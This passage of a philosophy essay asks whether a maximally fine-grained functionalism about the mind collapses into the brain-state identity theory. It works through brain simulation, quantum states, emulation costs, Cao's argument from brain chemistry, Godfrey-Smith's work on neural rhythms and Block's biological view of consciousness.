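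Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, describes the picture of nature behind this, using an example from Lycan's later work. In the example, the brain contains a device for recognizing faces. One of its parts, an analyzer, codes the features of the face. The analyzer consists of a projector that lays a grid over the image and a scanner that reports each square as a 0 or a 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which uses light-sensitive chemicals. Lycan invented the details, but they show how asking what each part is made of keeps revealing smaller parts with functions of their own.

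How much this counts against the identity theorist depends on whether she defines "neuron" purely by function. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with an artificial cell that does exactly the same things. If the identity theorist says that your pains are unaffected because the new cell does a neuron's job, she is a functionalist about cells. If she says that something has changed, she must think that neurons matter partly for what they are made of or where they came from, and she needs to explain why. Biologists do classify cells partly by structure and origin, so this answer is open to her. But at least some identity theorists seem to prefer the first answer. Wright, Colombo and Beard quote Thomas Polger's remark that "brain state" is often a placeholder for whatever the "working parts" of nervous systems turn out to be, and "working part" is clearly a functional term.

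Lycan did not think functionalists should join the identity theorists at the level of neurons. He found it empirically implausible that mental states are best identified with anything so specific. Cao quotes this remark and adds that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes us toward biological chauvinism. In a passage from his anthology *Mind and Cognition*, reproduced on a Lancaster University page, Lycan continued to deny that being a pain is simply being a certain neural firing.

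Another reason not to apply Lycan's point to the lowest levels is that by a thing's function he meant the purpose natural selection has given it, and he thought that talk of purposes becomes less and less appropriate at lower levels. A neuron plainly has such a purpose, but it is much less clear that a single water molecule in the neuron does. So Lycan's point supports the claim that a theory about neurons is a kind of functionalism better than it supports the same claim about molecules or quantum states, where "functional" can only mean "causal".

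Johnson agrees that cells are made of molecules and molecules of atoms, but he denies that a mental capacity is the top level of the same hierarchy. He compares it to a carrier of hereditary information, which *is* a segment of DNA, described by what it does, rather than something made of DNA in the way that a cell is made of molecules. One can break a function down into smaller functions, and a physical system into smaller parts, but to get from the functions to the parts one has to *identify* a function with the parts that carry it out. If Johnson is right, adding detail to a functional description never amounts to the identification that the collapse argument was supposed to deliver, though his example also suggests that such identifications are often correct.

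### Too much detail for the identity theory

A brain state belongs to many physical types, from very broad to extremely narrow, but step 5 refers to "the physical type" as if there were only one. The identity theorist needs a type that recurs. If pain is a type of brain state, you were in that state when you stubbed your toe and again when you burned your hand, and other people are sometimes in it too.

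At the finest grain, no state occurs twice. No two brains match molecule for molecule. Even a single brain differs from one time to another, because its molecules never stop moving, its cells constantly take in and expel material, and its synapses change as it learns. A mental state's effects also depend on what else is in the person's mind. A pain affects what she is thinking about, so a complete account of its effects will differ depending on whether she is thinking about lunch.

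A description of brain states needs surprisingly little detail before no state recurs. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, and a life of a hundred years contains about 3 × 10¹² milliseconds, so human brains have existed for fewer than 10²⁴ milliseconds. Suppose a description records just 200 yes-or-no facts about a brain in each of those milliseconds, and that the facts are independent and equally likely to go either way. The description then distinguishes 2²⁰⁰ states, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. There are at most about 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs of milliseconds to compare, so the chance that any two match is less than one in a trillion. The facts about a real brain are not independent, especially from one millisecond to the next, so more than 200 would be needed in practice, but a brain has tens of billions of neurons and vastly more molecules to describe.

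The finest-grained functionalism is much more chauvinistic than the identity theory. Putnam objected that the identity theory rules out pain in octopuses. But if pain were the complete physical state you were in at one moment after stubbing your toe, nobody else would ever have been in pain, and neither would you at any other moment.

Smart saw that types shrink in this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, he compares brain states to box hedges cut into the shape of peacocks. The peacocks look alike from a distance, but their twigs differ up close. If we insisted on complete concreteness, he says, each type would have a single member. He adds that even then functionalism and the identity theory would agree about what exists. That may be so, since a physicalist functionalist also thinks that each particular pain is a physical event. But this agreement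 is only token physicalism, which most functionalists accepted from the start. A type with one member also can't serve the scientific purpose that identity theorists have in mind. According to *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)*, identity claims are hypotheses that guide further research, and there is little to investigate about a state that occurs only once.

An identity theorist might reply, correctly, that pain is a large collection of complete physical states, joined by "or", rather than any single one, but she still has to choose a grain. To decide which states belong in the collection, she needs a rule that treats some differences between them as unimportant, and such a rule is a coarse-graining. If she requires only that the states be *similar*, she still has to say which respects matter, because any two brain states are similar in some respects and different in others.

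Smart thought that how finely to divide the types was a matter of degree, like how few hairs make a man bald. He expected his toothache today to be very similar to his toothache yesterday, quite similar to his wife's and somewhat similar to his cat's. A physical type can be legitimate even if it ignores detail. As Block points out, objects made of wood, metal and glass can all have the same average molecular kinetic energy. But the average ignores what the individual molecules are doing, so it wouldn't suit someone who wanted a physical type as fine as possible.

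It is not obvious what counts as describing the brain in more detail. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on a philosophy blog, observes that we can easily describe vision more and more finely, as color vision, then as trichromatic vision, and so on, but asks what the corresponding series would be for the brain. One could sort neurons into narrower kinds or move from neurons to their parts, and these are different ways of adding detail.

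So the identity theorist has to choose a grain too, which is a problem for the collapse argument. At the finest grain, premise 3 is true, but the types don't recur, so the resulting theory isn't the identity theory. At a grain coarse enough for pains to recur, such as the pattern of firing among certain kinds of neurons, the description omits some physical differences that have effects. Premise 3 is then false, and for all the argument shows, something quite unlike a brain in the omitted respects could satisfy the description. To derive the identity theory at that grain, one would have to show that only brains can produce the pattern, and the amount of detail in the description doesn't settle that.

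## Whether something other than a brain could share the finest organization

The collapse argument succeeds only if whatever satisfies the finest description is physically like a brain. Suppose a computer simulates somebody's brain, with a set of memory registers for each particle that holds its position, velocity and other properties, and keeps updating them according to the laws of physics. The computer is mostly silicon and metal, and its parts aren't laid out like a brain's. Whether it satisfies the finest description depends on the kind of terms the description uses.

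### Structural and physical descriptions

Two electrons are enough to show the difference. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be their positions along a line, with *x*₂ the larger, and let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be their velocities. The electrons repel each other, so if they move slowly and nothing else acts on them, then, treating them as classical particles:

- *x*₁ changes at the rate *v*₁, and *x*₂ at the rate *v*₂
- *v*₁ changes at the rate −*k*/(*x*₂ − *x*₁)², and *v*₂ at the rate *k*/(*x*₂ − *x*₁)²

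A purely structural description specifies only that four quantities depend on one another in this way. Four registers in a computer can satisfy it, apart from rounding errors. A physical description adds that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are positions in space, that the rates are per second, and that the electrons' charge causes the repulsion. The registers don't satisfy this description, because they stay in place on the chip.

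The two descriptions have the same grain, since each distinguishes exactly the same states of the electrons. The words for distance, time and charge exclude the registers, and such words would exclude them even in a coarse description. For example, "Sodium ions enter the cell" gives very little detail about a cell, but no ordinary computer satisfies it.

This creates a dilemma for the collapse argument. If the finest description is purely structural, a computer could apparently satisfy it, so even extreme detail wouldn't exclude a system for being made of the wrong material. If the description names charge, mass, distance and duration, it excludes the computer, but only because it uses physical terms. A defender of the argument can reply that the computer's registers don't really have the structure, or that a functionalist is entitled to use the physical terms.

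### How easily a structure can be satisfied

A purely structural description may be far too easy to satisfy. Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we learn from science almost nothing about the physical world except its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied the next year that a claim about structure alone has almost no content. If we number a million things that stand in some pattern of relations, and then number a million grains of sand, we can define a new relation that holds between two grains whenever the original relation holds between the things with the same numbers. The grains then have the same pattern. So the claim that *some* relation with a given structure holds among certain things amounts only to the claim that there are enough of them. A functionalist can answer that she means causal dependence, which the numbering doesn't create, but then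 her description is not purely structural.

Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism, argued in 1988 that even a rock goes through the states of any machine. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Changing signals from outside keep the rock from ever being in the same total state twice, so it passes through seven different one-minute states. On this argument, it runs a machine that alternates between A and B if we label the first, third, fifth and seventh states "A" and the others "B". Chalmers objects that this labelling matches only one run of the machine. However a real implementation got into a state, it must make the right transition from it, and this applies even to states that never come up. But he shows that this requirement is still too weak for machines without inputs. Anything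 with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it will implement all of them, because each dial setting provides a new series of states to label. He therefore uses automata whose total state divides into components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

### What the registers must do

For registers to count as causally related parts, each register's next value must depend on the values in the others, and must have done so whatever those values had been. A proper simulation meets this condition. Changing the number for one electron's position changes the numbers for other particles' velocities, just as moving the electron would have changed the velocities themselves. A program that plays back a recording fails the condition even though its numbers match the brain's history, because changing a number halfway through would change nothing later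 in the recording. The rule that says which register stands for which particle must also be fixed in advance, whereas Putnam labeled the rock's states to fit what the rock happened to do.

Some philosophers object to the appeal to what would have happened. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the series of states it passes through on one run. If experience depends only on what actually happens, a trace should be enough, and functionalism again risks implying that rocks are conscious. In *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean argues more generally against computational functionalism, the view that consciousness is the running of the right program. He claims that computation belongs to our description of a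 system and not to the system itself, so it can't be what consciousness is. The conditions on the registers weaken this objection, since it is a fact about the hardware whether changing one number would change another. Both objections apply to functionalism at most grains, and they don't show that a sufficiently detailed functionalism turns into the identity theory.

It is also doubtful whether registers are parts in the right sense. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, distinguishes concrete from interpretive ways of dividing up a system. In a concrete division, each part is a real thing made of some of the system's material. An interpretive division only states when the system *counts* as having a certain part in a certain state. Shiller says that the parts of a program are abstractions over the hardware, somewhat as companies are abstractions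 over people and paperwork.

If functionalists allow interpretive parts, some strange systems qualify as sharing the brain's finest organization. Shiller imagines a wall of frozen human brains, one for every state a brain can be in, and an arrow that a computer moves from each brain to the one that should come next, given the latest input. "The brain the arrow points to" changes exactly as a living brain does, and would have changed correctly had the input been different, yet every brain on the wall is inert. A functionalist could exclude the wall by requiring each part to be the same piece of material from one moment to the next. Ordinary computers can break this rule, because the operating system can move a variable to a different place in memory. But an engineer could build a computer that followed the rule by giving every variable its own permanent hardware.

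In an ordinary computer, the registers affect one another only through a processor, which reads a few numbers, does some arithmetic and writes the result. This matters under integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts jointly determine its future. Shiller reports that the theory's chief proponents predict that a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary processor would not be conscious. The theory also implies that certain complex arrangements of logic gates would be conscious. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to wire the computer differently, but it doesn't follow that the computer has to be made of cells.

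The defender of the collapse argument has a better objection, based on rounding. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what it would take to copy a brain in software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) write a system's dynamics as *x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *x* is its state and *I* its input. A second system emulates it, in their strict sense, if its states correspond one-to-one to those of the first and change by the same rule *f*. A digital register has a limited number of digits, so if position varies continuously, the register has to store some different positions as the same value. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow, the simulation will gradually depart from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, and suggest settling for a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

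An engineer can reasonably ignore small enough errors, but doing so is a form of coarse-graining. At the finest grain every error matters, so if physical quantities are continuous, a digital computer doesn't strictly satisfy even the structural description, because it has to round them. This limitation doesn't come from silicon, since a silicon device that represented positions by continuously varying voltages would not have to round them.

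### Writing physics into the description

The defender could instead accept the physical terms and say that functionalists may use them. Functionalists needn't think that minds are programs. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, Eric Schwitzgebel notes that a functionalist can require that the stimuli, the behavior and the causation inside the system be specified in noncomputational terms. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out that computational organization is only one kind, and that some of a system's causal properties may not carry over to other materials. They mention a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being, which would breathe out silicon dioxide, or sand, in an atmosphere like ours.

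A functionalist can count breathing out sand as a difference in what the duplicate does. But her theory would then exclude the duplicate because it specifies what comes out of the lungs, and even a very coarse-grained theory could specify that. If the collapse argument relies on such terms, it shows only that a physical description of a brain fits things with the physical properties it specifies.

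A more interesting reply is that "charge" is already a functional term. On Shoemaker's causal theory, properties are nothing more than the powers they give to things, so to say that an electron has a certain charge is only to say what it would do. But if charge is whatever plays a certain part in the pattern, it is unclear why the numbers in the computer's registers don't have charge. The natural answer is that an electron in your brain would repel any other electron that came near it, whereas the number that represents it affects only other registers. This answer excludes the computer and relies only on causal facts.

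However, the description now has to include how the particles in a brain would affect everything outside it, such as a magnet, a set of scales or the air in the room. As Block notes, functionalists have usually described inputs and outputs in physical language, so the defender can count these effects as outputs too. But they are a peculiar choice, since few functionalists have thought that how a person's head would deflect a passing electron is relevant to whether that person is in pain.

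### Ships in place of particles

Even a description full of physical terms leaves open what the particles themselves consist of. Block illustrates this with the elementary-particle people, whose tiny ships gradually replace the matter in a colonist's body. They can build ships this small because matter in their region of space is infinitely divisible. Each ship has a generator that gives off the radiation a real particle would, and a crew of experts on our particles who fly it the way a real particle would move. The resulting "oxygen" and "carbon" have all the chemical and physical characteristics of ours, except below the level of elementary particles.

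Block thinks no technique of psychology or neurophysiology would reveal any change in the colonist. By contrast, our neurophysiological theories don't apply to the population of China running a machine table. He suggests our intuitions about the two cases differ partly because we assume, not unreasonably, that our mental states depend on our psychology or neurophysiology. If that assumption is right, it doesn't matter to the mind what electrons are made of.

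The case challenges the idea of a finest grain. The colonist's brain satisfies the most detailed description that our physics can supply, but a description of the ships' engines and crews would be more detailed still. Since the matter in that region is infinitely divisible, any description of it could be more detailed. The collapse argument requires a finest level, and nobody knows for certain that even our own electrons have no parts.

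The case also weakens one way of excluding the computer. Since a register has circuits operating beneath it, someone might add to the description that nothing further happens beneath the parts it mentions. But this would also exclude the colonist, and if physicists discovered parts inside the electron, it would imply that nobody had ever been in pain. A functionalist who goes to the finest grain should therefore stop at the particles we know about, which means treating any differences below them as irrelevant.

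The case counts less against the claim that functionalism becomes the identity theory. An identity theorist who says that pain is a certain kind of neural firing can agree that the colonist has neurons, that they fire, and that he is in pain. The colonist is a counterexample to her view only if she insists that a brain must consist of genuine electrons and protons. The actual laws of nature also probably rule out matter of this kind, so the case is little help in determining what else could satisfy the finest description under those laws.

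### Quantum states

At the scale of atoms, physics is quantum mechanical, and a separate set of registers for each particle generally can't describe the state of the whole system. Particles that have interacted are usually entangled, so their joint state is more than a list of their individual states. The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which has two basic states, 0 and 1, and can be in any combination of them. The joint state of *n* qubits assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ strings of 0s and 1s. For 300 qubits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe.

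A classical computer that stored these numbers would have a register for each string, and no register would correspond to a single qubit. If the description is to exclude Blockhead, sharing a functional organization must mean having corresponding parts. In that case this computer doesn't share the qubits' organization, however accurately it predicts their behavior. This seems to me a serious problem for the computer with a register for each particle. But a quantum computer could have a group of qubits for each particle, and a qubit can be the polarization of a photon or a pair of energy levels in an atom. So quantum mechanics gives us a reason to think that only a quantum system could have the finest organization, but that system needn't be a brain.

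William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, published the no-cloning theorem in 1982. By this theorem, no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state onto a second system while leaving the first system unchanged. The theorem may seem to show something stronger, that the complete quantum state of a brain could never occur anywhere else. Its proof depends on the linearity of quantum processes, which means that what a process does to a sum of two states is the sum of what it does to each. Suppose a copier turns *a* into *aa* and *b* into *bb*. Leaving out constants, it must then turn *a* + *b* into *aa* + *bb*. But two copies of *a* + *b* would be (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *aa* + *ab* + *ba* + *bb*, which is a different state. So no process can copy all three of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*.

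The no-cloning theorem rules out making an exact copy of a system whose quantum state is unknown, but it allows two systems to be in the same state. Physicists routinely put many atoms of the same kind into their lowest energy state, because they know which state they want and how to produce it. Two systems could also arrive at the same state by chance. But nobody can take your brain, in whatever quantum state it happens to be in, and produce an exact duplicate while leaving you unchanged. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that quantum limits on scanning, more than a lack of computing power, may be the main obstacle to emulating a brain at this level. Still, something can be of the same type as your brain without having been copied from it. The theorem also applies to any physical system, including a second brain made of cells, so it gives the identity theorist no advantage.

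### The cost of simulating a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what a computer would need to run a human brain in real time at various levels of detail. They offered the figures only as orders of magnitude.

| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| Firing of individual neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Currents and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
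| Concentrations of proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Individual molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate |

The figure for individual molecules assumes 10²⁵ molecules, a thousand operations to update each one, and 10¹⁵ updates a second, for a total of 10⁴³ operations a second. That is about 25 orders of magnitude beyond the fastest supercomputers, which passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. Most of the experts at the workshop behind the study expected a successful emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

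In *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, McLean considers an exact quantum simulation of a brain on a classical computer. The number of operations roughly doubles with each additional particle, so a brain of 10²⁶ atoms would need about 2 to the power of 10²⁶ operations per step. Approximate methods that scale with the cube of the number of particles would need far fewer. McLean's figure for these is 10⁷⁵ operations per step, though the cube of 10²⁶ is 10⁷⁸. On a quantum computer, the number of operations might be roughly proportional to the number of particles.

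McLean uses these requirements to separate two claims. Theoretical computational functionalism is the claim that a computer simulation of a brain, with the physics perfect down to the atoms, would cause that brain's conscious experience. Practical computational functionalism is the same claim about a coarser simulation that runs at normal speed on a classical computer small enough to fit on the Earth. McLean regards the practical claim as closer to the original idea of functionalism, that some useful level of description between behavior and biology explains consciousness. Someone who thinks every coarser description leaves out something necessary for a mind could accept the theoretical claim and reject the practical one.

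The computing resources a simulation needs matter to the collapse argument mainly if the finest description includes duration. A structural description doesn't include duration, so a computer that took a billion years to simulate one second of brain activity could satisfy it. The computer might have to be larger than the observable universe, but the laws of nature don't obviously limit how much matter there is.

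If the description does specify durations, and the system must also send its outputs to a body on time, it is hard to see how any classical computer could simulate every molecule fast enough. McLean asks whether chips in the head could pass the work to a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to capture its energy. But the signals would take minutes to go back and forth, and the details of neural firing matter on scales much shorter than a second.

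This is probably the best argument that, under the actual laws of nature, only brains and things very like them could satisfy the finest description. Its weakness is that it requires the system to run at a particular speed. Block imagines intelligent creatures so slow that we would notice their conversations only in time-lapse films, which suggests that a mind could run much more slowly than ours. The argument also applies only to machines that calculate what molecules would do. A device whose own parts behaved like the molecules would not need to calculate this, and how far it could differ from a brain depends on which chemical functions of neurons other materials can perform.

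## Whether only brain tissue can do what brain tissue does

A functionalist may not have to describe single molecules before other materials drop out. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao argues that brain tissue may be the only thing that can do what brain tissue does, and her evidence comes from what neuroscientists already know about cells and their signals. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that physically different creatures share some psychological states. Cao treats this as an empirical bet, and she thinks forty years of neuroscience have made the odds much worse. In outline, her argument is:

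1. What a thing has to do limits what it can consist of.
2. Neurons and the cells around them do far more than fire.
3. Because of how brains evolved, these activities depend on one another and on the cells' metabolism, so one molecule often has several jobs.
4. A substitute would have to do all the jobs together, and under the actual laws of nature perhaps only brain tissue can.

The first step, that fewer materials can perform several functions together than any one of them alone, is easy to accept. Many materials can hold up a roof, but far fewer can also let in light. Philosophers' usual examples of multiple realizability, such as the carburetor, have a single clear function, so they make substitution look easier than it would be for something with dozens of overlapping functions.

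### What brain cells do besides fire

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing your brain cells one by one, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. Chalmers later used a similar story to argue that a system with the same organization would have the same experiences. Cao instead asks whether any chip could do what the cell does. She counts changes inside the cell among its outputs, because they affect how it will respond next time. So the chip has to both fire and learn as the neuron would have.

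One of her cases is nitric oxide. An ordinary neurotransmitter crosses the narrow gap at a synapse and binds to receptors on a particular cell. Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes. A neuron typically makes it when calcium enters at an active synapse, and the gas then spreads in all directions. In the cells it reaches, it can activate an enzyme that changes how excitable they are or how much transmitter they release. Whether it reaches a cell depends on the cell's distance from the source and on what lies between them, and the two cells needn't share a synapse. The gas also relaxes the walls of blood vessels, so the same signal affects the local blood supply.

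If the gas remains effective up to ten micrometers from its source, it fills a sphere of about 4,200 cubic micrometers. The cortex has very roughly one synapse per cubic micrometer, so a single source could affect thousands of synapses. Seth concludes from the case, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, that silicon replacements would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. He adds that dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas.

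Astrocytes are star-shaped, non-neuronal cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. They remove the transmitter glutamate after a neuron releases it, which affects how long the signal lasts. Transmitter that binds to an astrocyte can also raise the calcium level inside it, and the astrocyte may then release substances that strengthen or weaken signals at that synapse or others nearby. Cao cites an experiment in which Ma and colleagues found that astrocytes in fruit flies directly control startle responses and movement guided by chemicals. Researchers still dispute how astrocytes release some of these substances. But if astrocytes regulate synapses at all, a description that mentions only neurons omits part of what controls the neurons.

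The third case is ATP, the molecule that supplies most of a cell's energy. Pumps in a neuron's membrane use ATP to restore the balance of ions after the neuron fires. Neurons and astrocytes also release ATP as a signal, and enzymes outside the cell break it down into adenosine, which binds to its own receptors and generally makes neurons less active. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking some of these receptors. An engineer who replaced ATP with a different fuel would also remove two signals, ATP and adenosine. Guanosine, a chemical relative of adenosine, would not be an exact substitute for it because their effects on neurons only partly overlap.

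None of these cases is decisive alone. A radio signal that fades with distance could do something like the job of nitric oxide, and an engineer could add circuits that do the work of astrocytes. The difficulty is supposed to come from the combination. Cao borrows the term "generative entrenchment" from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A feature is entrenched when so many later features depend on it that changing it would disrupt them all, even if it was fairly arbitrary at first. ATP is plausibly such a feature.

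But entrenchment mainly shows that it is hard to change one part without changing the rest. Making the drivers on just one street switch sides would be disastrous, yet some whole countries drive on the left and others on the right. A brain with a different chemistry throughout might have the same overall organization as ours, even if no single molecule in ours is replaceable. Cao can reply that the new chemistry would have to reproduce all the interactions at once. That is a good reason to doubt that such a chemistry exists, but it doesn't prove that none does. Seth likewise says that such arguments don't rule out a silicon replacement.

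Cao also limits her doubts to the whole collection of states and processes that make up an animal's ordinary mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter for them, and she mentions artificial networks that reproduce aspects of human vision and hearing. She also warns against inferring multiple realizability from the fact that a system's output can take different forms. A chess program can announce its move in speech or on a screen, and people have to translate either form into chess, but it doesn't follow that the process behind the move could occur in any material.

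### Why the result is still functionalism

If Cao is right, functionalists and identity theorists could agree about which of the systems allowed by the actual laws of nature have minds. Such agreement is one of the four things "collapse" could mean, but the two sides would still give different explanations. A brute identity theorist says a silicon device isn't in pain because pain is a certain brain state and the device isn't in it. Cao says it isn't in pain because silicon can't do what brain tissue does. This is why she describes her view as functionalist, and she would have no ground for denying pain to a device that somehow did everything brain tissue does.

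A mind might require carbon chemistry without carbon being part of what makes it a mind. Similarly, the brain's grayish-pink color isn't one of its functional properties, but Cao thinks it plausible that no green-looking collection of materials could have exactly the brain's functional properties. If so, a green functional duplicate is impossible under the actual laws of nature, although nobody would say that being pink is part of what it is to think.

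Cao uses the same reasoning to exclude Blockhead and Aunt Hillary, a conversing ant colony in a story by Douglas Hofstadter. On her view, neither could have the functional organization that philosophers ascribe to it, because nothing built that way could do what a brain does. This would protect a detailed functionalism from many of the usual charges of liberalism, but not a functionalism on which a much coarser organization is enough.

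Daniel Dennett defended the idea behind Cao's position in *Are We Explaining Consciousness Yet?* (2001). He argued that the brain's chemical details matter only because of what the chemicals do. A substance that diffuses through the brain and changes how neurons respond has a function, so a functionalist should include it. Dennett was replying to people who thought functionalism was in trouble because neuroscientists kept finding that chemical details mattered. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad 2024) lists Dennett and Lycan as denying any sharp divide between the biological and the functional. Philosophers often classify Dennett as a behaviorist, but Cao says his arguments give a surprising amount of comfort to "this chauvinistic functionalist", meaning herself.

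Dennett's reply is convincing as a defense of functionalism, but it leaves open how much chemistry a functional description should include. Every molecule in the brain has effects, so a functionalist has to say which effects matter. If she counts them all, her description is again as fine-grained as possible.

### Energy

In a 2022 paper, *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that functionalists had overlooked energy. Any real system needs energy to process information, and how it gets and uses energy depends on its material. He concluded that thinking is not independent of its material. This is correct if "independent" means that the material makes no difference, but functionalists needn't claim that. The argument shows only that a mind needs some material that can supply and use energy, as neurons do with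 sugar and oxygen and chips do with electricity.

Seth describes a more specific argument from energy. An ordinary computer uses a lot of energy to continually correct errors and keep its 0s and 1s distinct. This lets a program give the same result on any suitable machine. Researchers call this "immortal" computation because the program can outlast any machine it runs on. Brains use energy very efficiently, so they probably don't work this way. If they compute at all, their computations are likely to be "mortal", meaning inseparable from the particular tissue that performs them.

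The argument is a good reason to expect that evolution didn't build brains like digital computers. But a less efficient device could still have the same organization at a coarser grain, just as Pelczar's Blockhead was supposed to think inefficiently. Seth allows that an ordinary computer might simulate mortal computations, but he replies that it would be performing different computations and that the simulation might not be exact. Whether this matters depends on how exact the match has to be.

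Seth gives a better example of how energy use and signaling are hard to separate. Chintaluri and Vogels found that some of a neuron's spikes help protect it from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen that metabolism produces. These spikes also travel to other cells as signals. So the pattern of firing, which even a fairly coarse neural description would include, depends partly on how the neuron keeps itself alive. A chip without this problem would need something else to make it fire at those times.

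### Patterns across the whole brain

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, credits Cao's influence but emphasizes a different feature of brains. Besides signals from cell to cell, nervous systems have large-scale dynamic patterns, such as the rhythms an EEG picks up from the scalp. These patterns depend partly on flows of ions across membranes, including flows too weak to make a neuron fire. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that the combination of cell-to-cell signaling and these more diffuse patterns is central to the biology of experience.

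He relies partly on experiments with fruit flies. In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved an object through a fly's visual field and found two electrical responses in its brain, one at 20 to 30 cycles a second and one slower. Reward affected the fast response but not the slow one. The fast response was sensitive to the object's shape but not to how it was lit against its background, and the reverse was true of the slow response. When the fly was in a sleep-like state, the fast response became much weaker but the slow one did not. The fast response therefore seemed to be related to attention.

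In 2020 Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, including van Swinderen, showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. When a fly attends to an object, that object's flicker rate shows up in the fly's brain activity. Flies usually prefer the larger object, and in the control condition their brain activity matched its flicker more closely. The researchers then paired the smaller object with a reward, using light to activate a reward circuit in the fly's brain. Afterward the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller object, and the brain's own fast rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

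These experiments connect the rhythm with attention, but they don't show that attention depends on it. The researchers manipulated reward, and the rhythm and the flies' attention changed together, so the rhythm might be a by-product. Going from attention to experience takes a further step, which Godfrey-Smith tries to support by describing what experience is like. At any moment, something is at the center of your attention, other things are in the background, and your mood and energy affect how all of it feels. He thinks we should expect this if experience depends on a widespread pattern that all the senses and many other factors can disturb at once. Block asked him why, in that case, the flicker of electric lights has no obvious effects on our experience, even though it might affect the brain's rhythms. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

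Even if Godfrey-Smith is right about the rhythms, it doesn't follow that only brain tissue can have them. He thinks engineers might build a machine with similar patterns, and that it might not need to be alive or made of the same materials as an animal. But the machine would have to actually have the patterns, not just calculate them. He also denies that anything made of a different material could be a perfect functional duplicate, since small differences in timing would remain.

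### Biology apart from its function

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block argues that the right computation may not be enough for consciousness, because the biological mechanisms that carry it out might matter too. As Pelczar points out, Cao thinks biology is necessary because it does something functional that nothing else can do, whereas Block thinks its contribution isn't functional.

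In a passage about Pylyshyn's chips that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Block says it might be hard to imitate transmitters that seep slowly into the fluid between cells, or channels that let molecules pass directly from one neuron to another. He then assumes that chips could replace the neurons anyway. Cao's case rests mainly on facts of this kind, but Block's objection doesn't depend on them. He thinks it begs the question to assume that a person's experience must stay the same if her behavior does.

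Block has suggested that the mechanism that matters is the way neurons convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back again. In a 2022 tweet quoted by Pelczar, he points out that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly in this way, and says we would be foolish to think this unimportant. This is weak evidence, because those systems are all animals from one planet and share many other features. Godfrey-Smith adds that the conversion makes sense simply as good design. A brain that broadcast chemicals without targeted connections would be slow, and a purely electrical one might have trouble rewiring itself through experience. He doesn't see why the conversion should help explain experience.

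In a January 2026 interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, Block described a possible case in which people behave the same way but have different experiences. The eye's red and green cones normally contain different pigments. One genetic variant puts the red cones' usual pigment in both kinds of cone, another puts the green cones' usual pigment in both, and either variant alone causes red-green colorblindness. Someone with both variants would have the pigments swapped. Block says that such people probably exist and would behave much like anyone else. If the rest of their visual system is connected in the usual way, red things may look to them as green things look to others. Block admits that we can't test the assumptions about the connections.

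The case counts against a functionalism based only on behavior. It is much less of a problem for neuron-level functionalism, because different cells respond to red light in these people, so their functional organization also differs.

According to Carroll's summary on Mindscape, Block accepts that different chemical reactions could support consciousness if they did the same sort of physiology. This brings him closer to Cao than Pelczar's contrast suggests, because two sets of reactions do the same physiology when they play the same role at a finer grain than the computation. If Block thinks that any system with that physiology would be conscious, he could be called a functionalist about physiology. If he thinks that such a system might still lack experience, he has to say that experience also depends on something that makes no difference to what the system does at that grain.

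### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He rejects the view that only carbon-based things can be conscious, since some other chemistry might support life. He distinguishes an epistemic version, on which we can *understand* consciousness only in light of our nature as living things, from an ontological version, on which consciousness itself depends in some stronger way on its living material. He considers the epistemic version easier to defend.

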